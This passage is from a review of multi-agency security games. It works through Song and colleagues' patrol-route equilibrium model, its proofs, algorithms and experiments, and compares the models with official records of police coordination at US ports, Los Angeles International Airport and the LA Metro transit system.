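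Becoming a follower makes more sense outside security. Castiglioni and colleagues mention markets in which a group of firms sets prices first, and elections in which some candidates announce their policies before others. A firm or a candidate can choose to wait, but a police force that leaves a joint plan still has patrols that the attacker can watch. The coalition models of 2021 and 2022 fit security better because a group that breaks away still commits to a plan that the attacker sees. *Learning Correlated Stackelberg Equilibrium in General-Sum Multi-Leader-Single-Follower Games* (Yu, Xu and Chen, 2022) also divides the players into several leaders and one follower, and proposes an equilibrium concept for those unequal roles.

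## Patrol routes and checkpoints: how equilibrium fails again and when it returns (2023 onwards)

In the 2018 theorem and the coalition models that followed it, a patrol guards one target at a time, but a real patrol car protects every neighbourhood on its route, and a checkpoint protects the blocks around it. The Boston simulation of 2013 included routes, but its two agencies shared a goal, and the best plan for a shared goal is always stable. In 2023, Song and colleagues combined routes and conflicting priorities in one model. They found that two agencies may have no stable plans, even though the model is otherwise mostly simpler than the earlier ones.

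### Routes through a city

The motivating example is a city whose neighbourhoods lie in layers between a starting point and an end point, with roads from each layer to the next. Local and federal police both send patrols from the start to the end. The local police care most about residents and local businesses, and the federal police care most about federal property. Each agency can send its whole force along one route, or split it among several routes to protect more neighbourhoods more thinly.

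Coverage here is an amount of protection, such as the average number of officers in a neighbourhood, so it can be greater than 1. The agencies' contributions add up, and no protection is wasted when two patrols meet. If one agency gives a neighbourhood coverage of 1 and the other gives it 0.5, the total is 1.5.

The attacker strikes the target with the least total coverage, and the attack always succeeds. Each agency's payoff depends only on which target is attacked, so the model needs no numerical payoffs, only each agency's ranking of the targets from the one it would most like the attacker to choose to the one it would least like. This is an extreme case of non-overlapping payoffs.

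The definition of equilibrium is the one from 2020, so an agency that deviates expects the attacker to break any tie against it.

Song and colleagues first impose the full-use rule, under which each agency must deploy all the protection its schedules give. Each agency has one unit of patrol effort to divide among its schedules. If each schedule protects a single target, an equilibrium exists, as in the earlier models, but if schedules protect even two targets, an equilibrium may not exist.

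### Four neighbourhoods without a stable plan

Four neighbourhoods form a square. Call them 11 and 12 in the top row, and 21 and 22 in the bottom row. Agency 1 can patrol either row, and agency 2 can patrol either column. Their rankings are:

| | Minds an attack least | Second | Third | Fears an attack most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 22 | 11 | 12 | 21 |
| Agency 2 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 22 |

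Agency 1 would rather have the attack on the diagonal from 11 to 22, and agency 2 would rather have it off that diagonal. If each agency sends its whole force to one row or column, exactly one neighbourhood has no coverage, and one of the agencies always wants to move:

| Agency 1 patrols | Agency 2 patrols | The attacker strikes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Left column | 22 | Agency 2 moves to the right column |
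| Top row | Right column | 21 | Agency 1 moves to the bottom row |
| Bottom row | Right column | 11 | Agency 2 moves to the left column |
| Bottom row | Left column | 12 | Agency 1 moves to the top row |

The last move brings the agencies back to the first row of the table.

Dividing the agencies' time between routes helps only in one special case. Suppose the attack is on 11. Agency 2 would prefer an attack on 12 or 21. If agency 1 spends more time in the bottom row, 12 has less coverage than 22, so agency 2 can move to the left column and send the attacker to 12. If agency 1 spends more time in the top row, agency 2 can move to the right column and send the attacker to 21. Agency 1 can prevent both moves only by spending exactly half its time in each row.

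Suppose agency 1 divides its time equally. If agency 2 moves to the left column, 12 and 22 tie, and agency 2 expects an attack on 22, the target it fears for most. If it moves to the right column, 11 and 21 tie, and it expects the attack to stay at 11, so it has no reason to make either move. If agency 2 also divides its time equally, ties deter agency 1 from moving in the same way. Every neighbourhood then has coverage 1, the attacker strikes 11, and the plans are an equilibrium.

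This equilibrium exists only because of the ties, and Song and colleagues remove it by changing the routes slightly. Each route now gives one of its two neighbourhoods a little less protection, 1 − ε, and gives a neighbourhood off the route a small amount, kε. (This ε describes the routes and is not the tolerance of an ε-equilibrium.) With ε = 0.001 and k = 100, the routes give:

| Route | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
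|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1, top row | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agency 1, bottom row | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Agency 2, left column | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Agency 2, right column | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose again that the attack is on 11, and let α be the share of time that agency 1 spends on the top row.

If agency 2 moves to the left column, 12 has coverage 0.1 + 0.9α, 22 has coverage 1.099 − 0.999α, and 11 and 21 both have more coverage than 12. The attacker therefore goes to 12, which agency 2 prefers to 11, unless 22 has no more coverage than 12, which happens only if α is at least 0.5261.

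If agency 2 moves to the right column, 11 has coverage 0.1 + 0.999α and 21 has coverage 1 − 0.9α. The attacker goes to 21, agency 2's favourite, unless α is at most 0.4739, in which case 11 has no more coverage than 21.

Agency 1 cannot meet both requirements at once. For example, if it divides its time equally, agency 2 can move to the left column, leaving coverage of 0.55 at 12 and 0.5995 at 22. There is then no longer a tie to discourage agency 2 from moving.

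The same argument with the agencies swapped rules out an attack on 12. Attacks on 21 and 22 are even less stable, because the agency that fears such an attack most can always prevent it. Agency 1 can patrol the bottom row, which sends the attacker to the top row, and agency 2 can patrol the right column, which sends the attacker to the left column.

Solving the inequalities with ε and k in place of 0.001 and 100 gives the same contradiction whenever ε is above zero and k is above 1, so an arbitrarily small change to the routes can destroy the equilibrium. Such examples are easy to get wrong, and Song and colleagues note that an earlier version of their paper contained an incorrect one.

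An approximate equilibrium doesn't help here. In the 2018 model, agencies could make the possible gain from changing plans as small as they liked by staying close to a tie. In this game, some agency can always move the attack to a target it ranks higher, and it gains the full difference in value between the two targets. If each step in the ranking is worth 1 to an agency, then under any set of plans, some agency can gain at least 1 by changing its own.

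### Letting patrols skip stops

Equilibrium fails here because the routes force agencies to guard places they would rather leave open. Agency 1 wants to protect 12 and minds an attack on 11 less, but a patrol of the top row protects both. The subset rule removes this constraint by letting an agency cover less than its routes allow.

With the original routes (ε = 0), the following plans are then an equilibrium with an attack on 11:

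| | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agency 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Agency 1 divides its time equally between the rows but skips targets 11 and 22, the two where it minds an attack least. Agency 2 always patrols the right column but skips target 12.

Agency 1 would gain only from an attack on 22. Agency 2 already gives 22 coverage 1, so to draw the attack there, agency 1 would have to give each of the other three targets coverage above 1, which none of its routes can do. Agency 2 would gain from an attack on 12 or 21, but to draw one it would have to raise the coverage of both 11 and 22 above 0.5. Each of its routes protects only one of them, so it can bring both to 0.5 at most, and it expects the attacker to break that tie against it.

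The altered routes no longer cause a problem either. Agency 1 now covers targets 12 and 21 at 0.55 each. Each of Agency 2's routes provides a total coverage of 1.1 across targets 11 and 22, so Agency 2 can raise both to 0.55 but cannot raise both above that.

Losing the subset rule is less serious for a single defender, who still has a best plan for each kind of attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example without the rule in which the best plan against an attacker who watches the patrols is not part of any Nash equilibrium, so it may be a poor plan against an attacker who does not watch. With two agencies that have different priorities, there may be no equilibrium at all.

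### Why two agencies always have an equilibrium

Song and colleagues prove that under the subset rule, two agencies have an equilibrium whatever their routes and rankings. The proof first simplifies the agencies' plans. Since an attack always succeeds, coverage at the attacked target is useless, and both agencies can withdraw it without upsetting an equilibrium. Each agency can then withdraw from every other target except those its rival would rather see attacked, and make its coverage equal across those. This remaining coverage serves only to stop the rival from moving the attack.

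For any group of targets S, let M₁(S) be the highest coverage that agency 1 can give to every target in S at once, and define M₂(S) the same way for agency 2. Adding a target to S never raises either number.

Suppose that the attack is on t. To move it somewhere better, agency 2 must raise the coverage of t, and of every target it fears for more than t, above that of some target it prefers. Agency 1 can prevent this by guarding the targets that agency 2 prefers. It succeeds if

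M₁(targets agency 2 prefers to t) ≥ M₂(t and the targets agency 2 fears for more).

Equality is enough, because agency 2 expects to lose ties. When this condition is met, we say that agency 1 can hold agency 2 at t. If t is already agency 2's favourite, agency 1 can hold agency 2 there without guarding anything.

An equilibrium with an attack on t exists if each agency can hold the other there. The proof shows that there is always such a target:

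1. Let H₁ be the targets at which agency 2 can hold agency 1, and H₂ the targets at which agency 1 can hold agency 2. Neither group is empty, since each contains at least one agency's favourite target.
2. If agency 2 can hold agency 1 at some target, it can also hold it at any target that agency 1 likes better, because agency 2 then has fewer targets to guard and agency 1 has more to raise. H₁ therefore consists of the targets at the top of agency 1's ranking, down to some point. The same is true of H₂ and agency 2's ranking.
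3. Suppose that H₁ and H₂ have no target in common. Take the highest target in agency 1's ranking that is outside H₁. The targets that agency 1 prefers to it are exactly those in H₁. Agency 2 cannot hold agency 1 there, so M₂(H₁) is less than the coverage that agency 1 can give to all the targets outside H₁. Those targets include all of H₂, and a smaller group is at least as easy to cover, so M₂(H₁) < M₁(H₂).
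4. The same argument with the agencies exchanged gives M₁(H₂) < M₂(H₁). Both inequalities cannot be true, so H₁ and H₂ must share a target.

The proof also gives an algorithm. For each target, it calculates the four numbers in the two conditions, using one linear program for each number, and checks whether both conditions hold. With 100 targets, it solves at most 400 linear programs. The next table shows the results for the four neighbourhoods with the original routes.

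| Attack on | Can agency 1 hold agency 2? | Can agency 2 hold agency 1? | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Yes (0.5 against 0.5) | Yes (1 against 0.5) | Yes |
| 12 | Yes (1 against 0.5) | Yes (0.5 against 0.5) | Yes |
| 21 | Yes (nothing to guard) | No (0.5 against 1) | No |
| 22 | No (0.5 against 1) | Yes (nothing to guard) | No |

The first row gives the equilibrium already described. The game also has another kind of equilibrium, with an attack on 12, where agency 2 does better and agency 1 does worse. As in the 2018 model, the theory does not determine which one the agencies will reach.

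### Equilibria that both agencies dislike

Some equilibria are bad for everyone. Song and colleagues describe two agencies that would both prefer an attack on the first of three targets to one on the second, and an attack on the second to one on the third. Each patrol can guard any one target. Suppose both agencies nevertheless guard the first target full-time. The second and third are then unguarded, and the attacker strikes the second.

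Neither agency can improve this outcome alone. If one of them withdraws from the first target, the other still gives it coverage 1, and the agency that moved cannot raise both of the other targets above 1. Yet both would be better off if they stopped patrolling and let the attacker strike the first target. That outcome is also an equilibrium.

Two agencies can always avoid such a result in principle. Song and colleagues prove that if both prefer an attack on target j to one on target t, and there is an equilibrium in which t is attacked, then there is also one in which j is attacked. This follows from the second step of the existence proof, because an agency is easier to keep from deviating when the attack is on a target it likes better. The algorithm can therefore check every target and discard any equilibrium if both agencies prefer another. In practice, the agencies would also have to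 change their plans together, since neither gains by changing alone.

### Three or more agencies

The existence proof compares each agency with a single rival, and it doesn't extend directly to three agencies. Song and colleagues prove existence for any number of agencies only under the further condition that schedules are monotone. A schedule is monotone if it never gives a target more coverage than another target that the agency is more afraid of seeing attacked.

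The algorithm for this case asks how high each agency could raise a given target together with every target it fears for more. Suppose that three agencies guard targets A, B and C, and that these levels are:

| Agency | Targets, from most to least feared for | Level at A | Level at B | Level at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
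| Highest level | | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The algorithm picks the target whose highest level is lowest, here B, and leaves it unguarded. Every other target gets coverage 2, which is B's highest level, from an agency that can reach that target's own highest level. Agency 1 therefore guards A and agency 2 guards C, and the attacker strikes B.

No agency can move the attack to a target it prefers, because it would have to give B more than 2 and none can. This step relies on the monotone condition. Without it, an agency might be able to give B a lot of coverage by a route that skips the targets it is more worried about, and the levels in the table would understate what it could do.

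Agency 3 does badly in this example. An attack on B would hurt it most, but it is too weak to raise B's protection above that of the other two targets, so it cannot keep the attacker away from B.

The condition is quite restrictive. A patrol that protects a single target satisfies it only if that target is the agency's top priority. In the 2018 model, agencies could send patrols to any single target and an equilibrium still always existed, so monotone schedules are sufficient for existence but not necessary. Song and colleagues do not prove that an equilibrium always exists for three or more agencies under the subset rule alone, nor do they give an example without one.

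### Networks with too many routes to list

A linear program with one variable for each route is impractical for a large road network. If a network has 20 layers of five neighbourhoods each, and a patrol can move at most one place up or down between layers, there are about 900 million possible routes.

Song and colleagues avoid listing the routes by treating patrols as a flow. One unit of patrol effort enters the network at the start and leaves at the end, and the same amount enters and leaves each neighbourhood in between. The flow through a neighbourhood is its coverage, and every such flow corresponds to some division of effort among complete routes. The program therefore needs only one variable for each road, and the 20-layer network has 247 roads between its layers.

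This works because the existence proof and the algorithm depend only on the coverage an agency can achieve, not on how it achieves it. The method applies to any network with a start, an end and one-way roads that never lead back to a place already visited.

### Experiments on random games

To test the algorithms, Song and colleagues generated three kinds of games and gave the agencies random rankings of the targets:

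- Random schedules: each schedule gives each target a random whole number of units of protection from 0 to 10. In some games, each schedule protects only some of the targets.
- A grid based on Manhattan: the city police and a VIP's security detail guard an event with checkpoints, each of which protects all buildings within a certain distance. The grid ranges from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10 buildings.
- Layered networks: patrols follow routes like those in the motivating example.

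They ran 100 trials for each setting on a desktop computer and reported average running times. For two agencies under the subset rule, the time grew faster than linearly with the number of targets, as expected, because more targets mean more and larger linear programs. It grew only linearly with the number of schedules, which surprised them because linear programs usually slow down more than that. They suggest that the problems may have been small for modern software, or that the software may have exploited some structure in them. Neither the number of targets that each schedule protected nor the reach of the checkpoints affected the running time.

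With monotone schedules and more than two agencies, running time grew in proportion to the number of agencies. An extra agency therefore adds much less computation here than in the Boston simulation, where Jiang and colleagues stopped at two. But Jiang and colleagues were looking for the best independent plan, while these algorithms look only for a stable one.

In their experiments, Song and colleagues also measured what they call the cost of partnership, which is how many places an agency drops down its ranking of targets when a second agency is present. An agency on its own could always get the attack it minds least, but with a second agency it usually has to accept one it ranks lower. In the game with four neighbourhoods, agency 1 alone would have the attacker strike 22. With agency 2 present, the attacker strikes agency 1's second or third choice, depending on the equilibrium.

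A game may have several equilibria, so the researchers recorded this loss for the agency's best equilibrium, for its worst, and on average. They left out any equilibrium that both agencies would give up for another. The number of targets the attacker might strike in the remaining equilibria grew in proportion to the size of the game. As a share of all targets, it fell at first and levelled off at around 100 targets. Two agencies in a large city would therefore have many stable outcomes to disagree about, and a fast algorithm that finds all of them does not settle the disagreement.

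Random rankings make the two agencies' priorities unrelated, which may be unrealistic. A city police force and a VIP's bodyguards would probably agree that some buildings matter very little. If they did, they would lose less from partnership than the agencies in these games do.

### Patrols that only move the attack

If every attack succeeds, as the model assumes, patrols are useful only for sending the attacker to a place that matters more to someone else. This leads to the strange result that an agency on its own would do best not to patrol at all, as would two agencies with the same ranking of targets. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that officers may be unable to stop a determined terrorist, but that a strong presence in crowded places can deter attacks there and push them somewhere less populated. That is plausible for some attacks, but much less so for burglary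 or illegal fishing, where a patrol on the spot can often stop the crime.

The assumption also hides a drawback of the subset rule. With the original routes and the full-use rule, the agencies' equilibrium gave all four neighbourhoods coverage 1. If patrols may skip stops, those plans are no longer stable, because Agency 2 can still divide its time equally between the columns but skip neighbourhoods 12 and 21. This reduces their coverage to 0.5 and draws the attack to one of them. In every equilibrium of this game under the subset rule, the attacked neighbourhood has coverage of at most 0.5.

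Agency 1 cannot make up for this by protecting 11 itself. Suppose it added coverage of just 0.01 at 11 on its way through the top row. Agency 2 could then spend 0.495 of its time at 11 and 0.505 at 22. Both would have coverage 0.505, and the attacker would go to 12 or 21, where coverage is only 0.5. Agency 1 therefore has to leave 11 unguarded to keep the attack there. Agency 2 could safely guard 11 up to half the time, but in this model it has no reason to.

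If patrols could stop some attacks, the agencies would care about coverage at the attacked target, and the proof could no longer begin by removing that coverage. Song and colleagues suggest further work on payoffs that depend on coverage, and on coverage that does not add up across agencies. The second case would include two agencies that randomize their patrols independently, so that one patrol sometimes duplicates the other.

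They consider the subset rule reasonable, since a patrol may deliberately relax its guard in areas of lower priority to encourage attacks there. An officer can do this, but it only works if the attacker notices. Someone who watches a patrol car drive through 11 cannot easily tell whether the officers inside are paying attention. To leave 11 visibly unguarded, agency 1 would have to take another road, which would make its route a different schedule. A police force would also have to accept inviting an attack on a neighbourhood it is supposed to protect.

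### Related work since 2023

Much of the recent work on several defenders is about pursuit rather than patrol plans. In *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026), identical defenders guard a boundary against a faster attacker, and the results help a designer choose between more defenders, faster ones and ones with a longer reach. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026), the defenders receive information about the attackers late. In one simulation with three defenders and three attackers, two defenders catch one attacker together and the third catches another, while the last attacker reaches the target because no defender is available to stop it. The defenders in both papers work as a team, so neither paper addresses whether agencies with different priorities can settle on stable plans.

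*Information Design for Multiple Interdependent Defenders* (2023) is closer to the problem of the local and federal police. A principal, such as a coordinating authority, knows something the defenders do not, and privately sends each of them a message based on it. Every defender must be willing to follow the messages. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best system of messages that meets this requirement, and a faster method for a weaker requirement, under which each defender decides whether to follow the messages before seeing its own. In experiments, choosing carefully what to reveal protected the targets much better. An authority that cannot command the agencies may therefore still influence them through what it tells them, provided it knows more than they do.

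Zhang generalises the mediator from the earlier game of chicken. The mediator privately advises team members, who have different payoffs. In a co-opetition equilibrium, no member gains by disobeying the mediator, and the adversary's strategy is a best reply to the team's joint plan.

The mediator gives the adversary no instructions, because an adversary has no reason to follow them. In one of Zhang's examples, a mediator who advises both sides could get the team an average payoff of 5.25. (The paper gives 4.25, but its payoffs work out to 5.25.) But the adversary does equally well by ignoring the advice and always choosing the same action, which lowers the team's payoff to 1.5.

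A co-opetition equilibrium exists in every finite game of this kind, because any Nash equilibrium provides one. Finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast method, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the team's gain is the adversary's loss and each member's gain from any deviation is proportional to the team's, for instance because one agency always loses twice as much as another. Proportionality fails when an agency can gain from a change that harms the team, as when one police force diverts an attack to another force's priority target.

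This existence result does not solve the problem with patrol routes. Zhang holds the adversary's strategy fixed when checking whether a member would gain by disobeying. In a security game, the attacker sees the new patrols and may choose another target. The cycle in the game with four neighbourhoods arises only because the attacker responds to each change. If the attacker kept striking 11 whatever the agencies did, neither agency would gain by changing its patrols, because its payoff depends only on where the attack happens. Any plans that made 11 a least-covered target would be stable.

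## What is recorded of police agencies that share an area

In most of the models with several defenders, each agency plans its own patrols, the agencies rank the targets differently, and the attacker goes wherever protection is weakest. Official reviews of American ports, Los Angeles International Airport and the Los Angeles transit system provide some evidence on these assumptions. The reviews were meant to solve practical problems, not to test a theory, so the evidence is mostly about radios, contracts and meetings, and only indirectly about coverage.

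### Shared planning at American ports

In 2013, Jiang and colleagues reported that Coast Guard and police boats at major ports had no central scheduling. The SAFE Port Act of 2006 had already required interagency operations centres at high-priority ports within three years, so that the Coast Guard, customs officers, local police and others could share information and coordinate their work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Maritime Security* (2012) that the Coast Guard had missed the October 2009 deadline. A year later, none of its 35 regional commands, called sectors, had a fully working centre.

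The Coast Guard scored each sector's progress in October 2010. The averages were:

| Requirement | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Regular coordination meetings | 57% |
| Joint operations, such as patrols and boardings | 52% |
| Shared view of schedules and known events | 51% |
| Clear rules on which agencies take part, and how | 29% |

The score for shared schedules is the most relevant to the models, because agencies that cannot see each other's schedules can hardly plan around them. Boston, the port in the 2013 simulation, met between 30% and 55% of all the criteria, while New York and Los Angeles–Long Beach met between 55% and 80%. These figures may be too low, because the sectors didn't know how headquarters would measure their progress and said they had left out relevant information.

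The Coast Guard also built WatchKeeper, an online system for following ships and planning joint operations. By September 2011 it had given access to 233 outside partners, but 192 of them did not log on that month, and only six logged on more than five times. When GAO asked non-users why, seven said that WatchKeeper did not help with their own missions, five had trouble with a firewall, and five said that they could already exchange information with the Coast Guard in person. The low use therefore doesn't prove that the agencies failed to coordinate.

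San Diego had made more progress than any other sector, yet only four of its outside partners had WatchKeeper accounts. Federal, state and local agencies there met every week to plan joint operations against smuggling. In 2008 the Coast Guard had recognised five of the ten most advanced sectors for their close collaboration, so at least some of their success came from existing working relationships rather than the new system.

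A more recent GAO audit was more favourable. At 16 selected field units, the Coast Guard and US Customs and Border Protection generally followed five recommended practices for working together. At one location, the Coast Guard was short of staff and relied on other federal agencies, including customs, to help board vessels. But both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, so the result is weaker evidence about cooperation with city or state police.

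Real ports therefore seem to fall between the 2013 models. Their agencies do not use a single random draw to assign all their boats, but many of them meet regularly, so few can be planning as if they were alone. Planning that way accounted for most of the simulated losses at Boston when the targets had similar values.

### Two police forces at one airport

Los Angeles International Airport comes closer to the models in which agencies guard the same targets. Its own police division has about 1,110 officers, security staff and civilians, and the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) also patrols there under a joint agreement.

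In November 2011, a 27-member panel appointed by the mayor published a review of security at LAX. According to Our Weekly's *LAX safer than 9/11* (2011), the panel considered LAX safer after the airport had spent $1.6 billion on security over a decade, but wanted better communication between the police agencies. Law Officer's *LAX Makes Over $1 Billion in Security Improvements since 9/11* (2011) also lists better coordination between the airport's police and the city's among the panel's recommendations.

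At a city council meeting in May 2011, an airport police representative argued against a merger that would have put all the patrols under one command (Los Angeles City Clerk, 2011). The speaker cited a $900,000 consultants' study that had recommended keeping the forces separate, and said voters had taken the same view when they rejected a ballot measure. The speaker's force had an obvious interest in the question, so the statement is better evidence of resistance to a merger than of whether one would have worked.

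On 1 November 2013, a gunman killed a Transportation Security Administration officer in Terminal 3 of Los Angeles International Airport and wounded three other people. The fullest account is *Active Shooter Incident and Resulting Airport Disruption* (2014), which the airport's owner, Los Angeles World Airports, prepared with an outside consultant. LAPD and customs officers already on duty at the airport joined the pursuit, and airport police arrested the gunman less than eight minutes after he entered the terminal. Having separate forces did no obvious harm at this stage.

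The difficulties began when more than 20 agencies arrived to help secure the airport. Most of their radios did not work with those of the airport police. Senior LAPD and fire commanders did not know what the others were doing or where the airport police had set up their command post, and both departments set up their own. The LAPD noticed the duplication and had moved to the airport police post by 10:05. The joint command held its first planning meeting at 11:00, more than an hour and a half after the arrest.

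The radio problem also made it hard to track which areas officers had searched. Commanders without that information may send two teams to one place and none to another, as can happen with independent patrols. But this was an emergency, so it is weak evidence of how the two forces scheduled their everyday patrols. The airport police, the LAPD and the fire department also took part in the review of their own work.

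The airport responded better to false reports of a shooter in 2016. Local and federal police, airport staff and other responders formed a joint command at the start, according to Los Angeles World Airports' *New Technology, Security Enhancements Critical in Response to False Active-Shooter Reports*. That is the airport's own assessment, but it suggests that agencies can fix some coordination problems without merging.

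### Three police forces on one transit system

Under contracts signed in 2017, LA Metro, the county's transit authority, has paid the LAPD, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department and the Long Beach police to patrol its trains, buses and stations. According to LA Metro's *Transit Community Public Safety Department Implementation Plan* (2024), the forces divided the system along jurisdictional boundaries and together deployed 386 officers a day. This arrangement is closer to the models in which each agency guards its own targets. It leaves little room for duplicate patrols, but an offender can still cross from one force's area to another's.

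LA Metro complained that each force had its own methods and followed Metro's directives inconsistently. It wanted officers to be visible on foot and on trains, but had little influence over where they went. It had already tried to replace the contracts, and received bids in October 2022. Metro later told its board that it cancelled the tender because two of the bidding agencies objected to the specified work and the contract terms.

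These disputes show that agencies sharing an area can want different things. The models assume that the forces disagree about which station they would least like to see attacked, and a dispute over foot patrols doesn't reveal whether they do. The clearest conflict was also between the police and their customer, and most of the models don't include a customer.

Auditors working for Metro's inspector general then found that nobody could say exactly how much protection the forces provided. LA Metro's *Metro Transit Security Performance Audit for Fiscal Years 2023 and 2024* (2025) lists several reasons:

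- Metro had not set minimum levels for a visible police presence.
- Neither the LAPD nor the Sheriff's Department reported how often its officers boarded trains in fiscal year 2023, and the Long Beach police supplied estimates.
- From July 2023, sheriff's deputies logged their tasks and locations by phone, but Metro had no direct access to the database and could not check the entries.

In the models, the attacker and every agency know how much coverage each agency provides, but at Metro even the organisation paying for the patrols could not verify them.

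The same audit is evidence that the agencies did not plan entirely separately. During the audit period, Metro began meeting weekly with the three forces to review crime trends and adjust their deployments together. The auditors thought these meetings had given Metro more influence over where officers went.

The Sheriff's Department and Metro also disagreed about invoices. Under its contract, the department owes Metro a credit for any day when it provides less than 98% of the promised patrol time. It credited about $60,500 on the invoices for January to March 2024. In LA Metro's *Office of the Inspector General (OIG) Fiscal Year 2024 Billings Report Supplement* (2026), auditors calculated that the department owed a further $1.89 million, because it had measured the shortfall against lower daily targets than it had promised. The department accepted that the targets were lower, but said Metro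 had approved a different distribution of patrol time over the week.

The auditors also found that the LAPD had overcharged by $1.61 million on three monthly invoices by using out-of-date overhead rates, and that the Long Beach police had overcharged by about $230,000. Those errors concern prices and expenses, so only the sheriff's case raises doubts about how much patrolling took place. None of this looks like the over-protection that Lou and Vorobeychik predicted, but the agencies in their model pay for their own protection, whereas these forces billed Metro.

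### Metro's plan for its own police

In June 2024, Metro's board approved a plan to replace the contracts with an in-house department over five years. The department would divide the system into six zones and assign each officer to the same zone every day. Recruits would get four weeks of training specific to transit, whereas contract officers got four hours.

Metro estimated that its own department could deploy the same number of police for $154 million a year, compared with $194 million under the contracts. It chose a version of the department that would cost almost as much as the contracts but add 227 unarmed staff a day, such as outreach workers. But Sheriff Robert Luna, whose department stood to lose its contract, told the board that the change would cost $227 million more a year, according to Long Beach Watchdog.

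The change is still under way. In early 2026, LA Metro planned to hire about 600 sworn officers (LA Metro, 2026). Recruitment opened in June and drew 950 applications on the first day (Metro Magazine, *LA Metro Sworn Officer Recruitment Draws 950 Applications on First Day*, 2026) and a total of 2,400 within weeks (Police1, *Beyond our expectations*, 2026). In 2024, Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles and then chair of Metro's board, said the new force would probably not be ready until after the 2028 Olympics.

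Other forces will remain involved in the meantime. LA Metro's *Violent, Societal Crimes Decrease for Second Consecutive Year* reports that the LAPD and the Sheriff's Department still work under contract. Aragon (2026), in *Santa Monica nearing agreement to allow local police to patrol*, reported that in September 2026 Santa Monica was close to an agreement that would let its own police patrol platforms on one of Metro's lines. Even a complete in-house department would police only the transit system, and city police would still be responsible for the streets outside the stations.

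### Whether offenders move to less protected places

In the models, defenders conflict mostly because protecting one place sends the attacker to another. The records from Los Angeles and the ports provide very little evidence on whether this happens.

The airport police do plan for attackers who study their patrols, by randomly varying patrols and vehicle checkpoints as in the first security games. Officers were running several of these checkpoints on the morning of the 2013 shooting. The reviewers thought the gunman might have passed through one, and noted that if he did, the officers neither deterred nor detected him. A single case proves little, but some attackers may not respond to visible protection at all.

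Crimes on buses and trains are common enough to study statistically. Metro reported that violent crime on the transit system fell for a second consecutive year, but that cannot show whether offenders stopped offending or moved to nearby streets. Comparing stations is also unreliable, because Metro's police concentrated on hot spots as they appeared and Metro paid for extra patrols after crime had risen. Stations with more police might therefore have more crime even if every patrol reduced it.

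A convincing test needs a change in protection that is unrelated to recent crime, such as a new device that goes on sale in one region before another. Researchers can then compare crime in the protected area, in neighbouring areas and in places too far away to be affected. If crime rises in the neighbouring areas but not farther away, offenders have probably moved, whereas if it falls in the neighbouring areas, the protection has probably helped them too.

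Hidden protection such as LoJack can help neighbours, and visible patrols may also help them if they lead to the arrest of someone who would otherwise have committed crimes in both areas. The patrol models leave this out because their attacker strikes once and never goes to prison beforehand. Where arrests matter, a neighbour's patrols may do more good than harm, and agencies have less reason to compete. The effect probably differs between a burglar who works near home and a terrorist who can choose any target in a city.

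### Why coordination fails

The reviews give a fairly detailed picture of what keeps agencies apart, and much of it has nothing to do with diverting attacks.

The SAFE Port Act required the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, to set up joint centres but did not compel other agencies to take part. Several agencies within the department refused to sign an agreement on how the centres would work, and the department did not instruct its own agencies to join until December 2011. California law requires neighbouring police to help in an emergency when another force asks, but everyday cooperation depends on voluntary agreements.

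Budget problems hindered cooperation even where agencies were willing. The money for the port centres arrived 14 months after the law. The Navy later withdrew its staff from the harbour centres it shared with the Coast Guard. In Jacksonville, the Coast Guard lost the building and its access to the Navy's sensors. Coast Guard officials blamed the withdrawal on a lack of funds and other priorities.

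Information did not always reach the people who needed it. GAO's *Maritime Security* (2005) found that new arrangements had improved information sharing at ports, but that security clearances for officials outside the federal government still needed attention. At the Los Angeles airport, the radio problem was partly a result of modernisation. The airport police had spent $5.4 million on a system that met national standards. Because neighbouring forces had not yet upgraded, the airport police could reach them only through a single shared channel. Like screening in Kunreuther and Heal's model of two airlines, the new radios were worth much more if others made the same investment.

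Problems of command also arose within agencies. On the day of the shooting, the airport police made little use of the airport's operations centre, although it belonged to the same organisation as their command post. At least four of the airport's units sent emergency notices, often to overlapping lists, and some important recipients heard nothing until 10:54. Police commanders concentrated on the security threat and paid less attention to stranded passengers and reopening the airport. On the transit system, Metro's security officers could not make certain arrests and often had to wait for police from another force.

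The incentives in these accounts are also more ordinary than those in the models. The airport's reviewers pointed out that units would supply information to the operations centre only if they expected something useful back. WatchKeeper had the same weakness. The Coast Guard designed it mainly in consultation with customs officials, and many of the other agencies it was meant for saw little reason to use it. Official reviews don't describe any agency wanting to push attackers towards its neighbour, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such an agency would be unlikely to tell an auditor.

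The models represent some of these causes, but usually in a simplified form:

| Cause | What some models include | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Planners who can only recommend patrols | Duties that apply only in emergencies |
| Budgets | A fixed number of patrols or a price for coverage | Partners who leave when their funding ends |
| Information | Private priorities, and teams that lose contact | Agencies that cannot check each other's patrols |
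| Command | Separate control of each agency's patrols | Divisions within an agency |
| Incentives | Each agency's losses from an attack | The effort of sharing, and payment for patrol time |

These omissions matter when applying the results. A planner could compute a stable set of patrols for the three forces on the Metro, but could not confirm that each force was following its part. The price of miscoordination also measures only the loss from independent random draws, so it would exclude any loss from the hour and a half that passed before the commanders at the airport planned together.

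### No field test of separate agencies

No deployment or field test has been reported for any model in which agencies plan separately or have conflicting priorities. ARMOR, IRIS and the Coast Guard's system each had a single defender. The closest case is the field experiment by Delle Fave and colleagues, which involved teams with a common goal.

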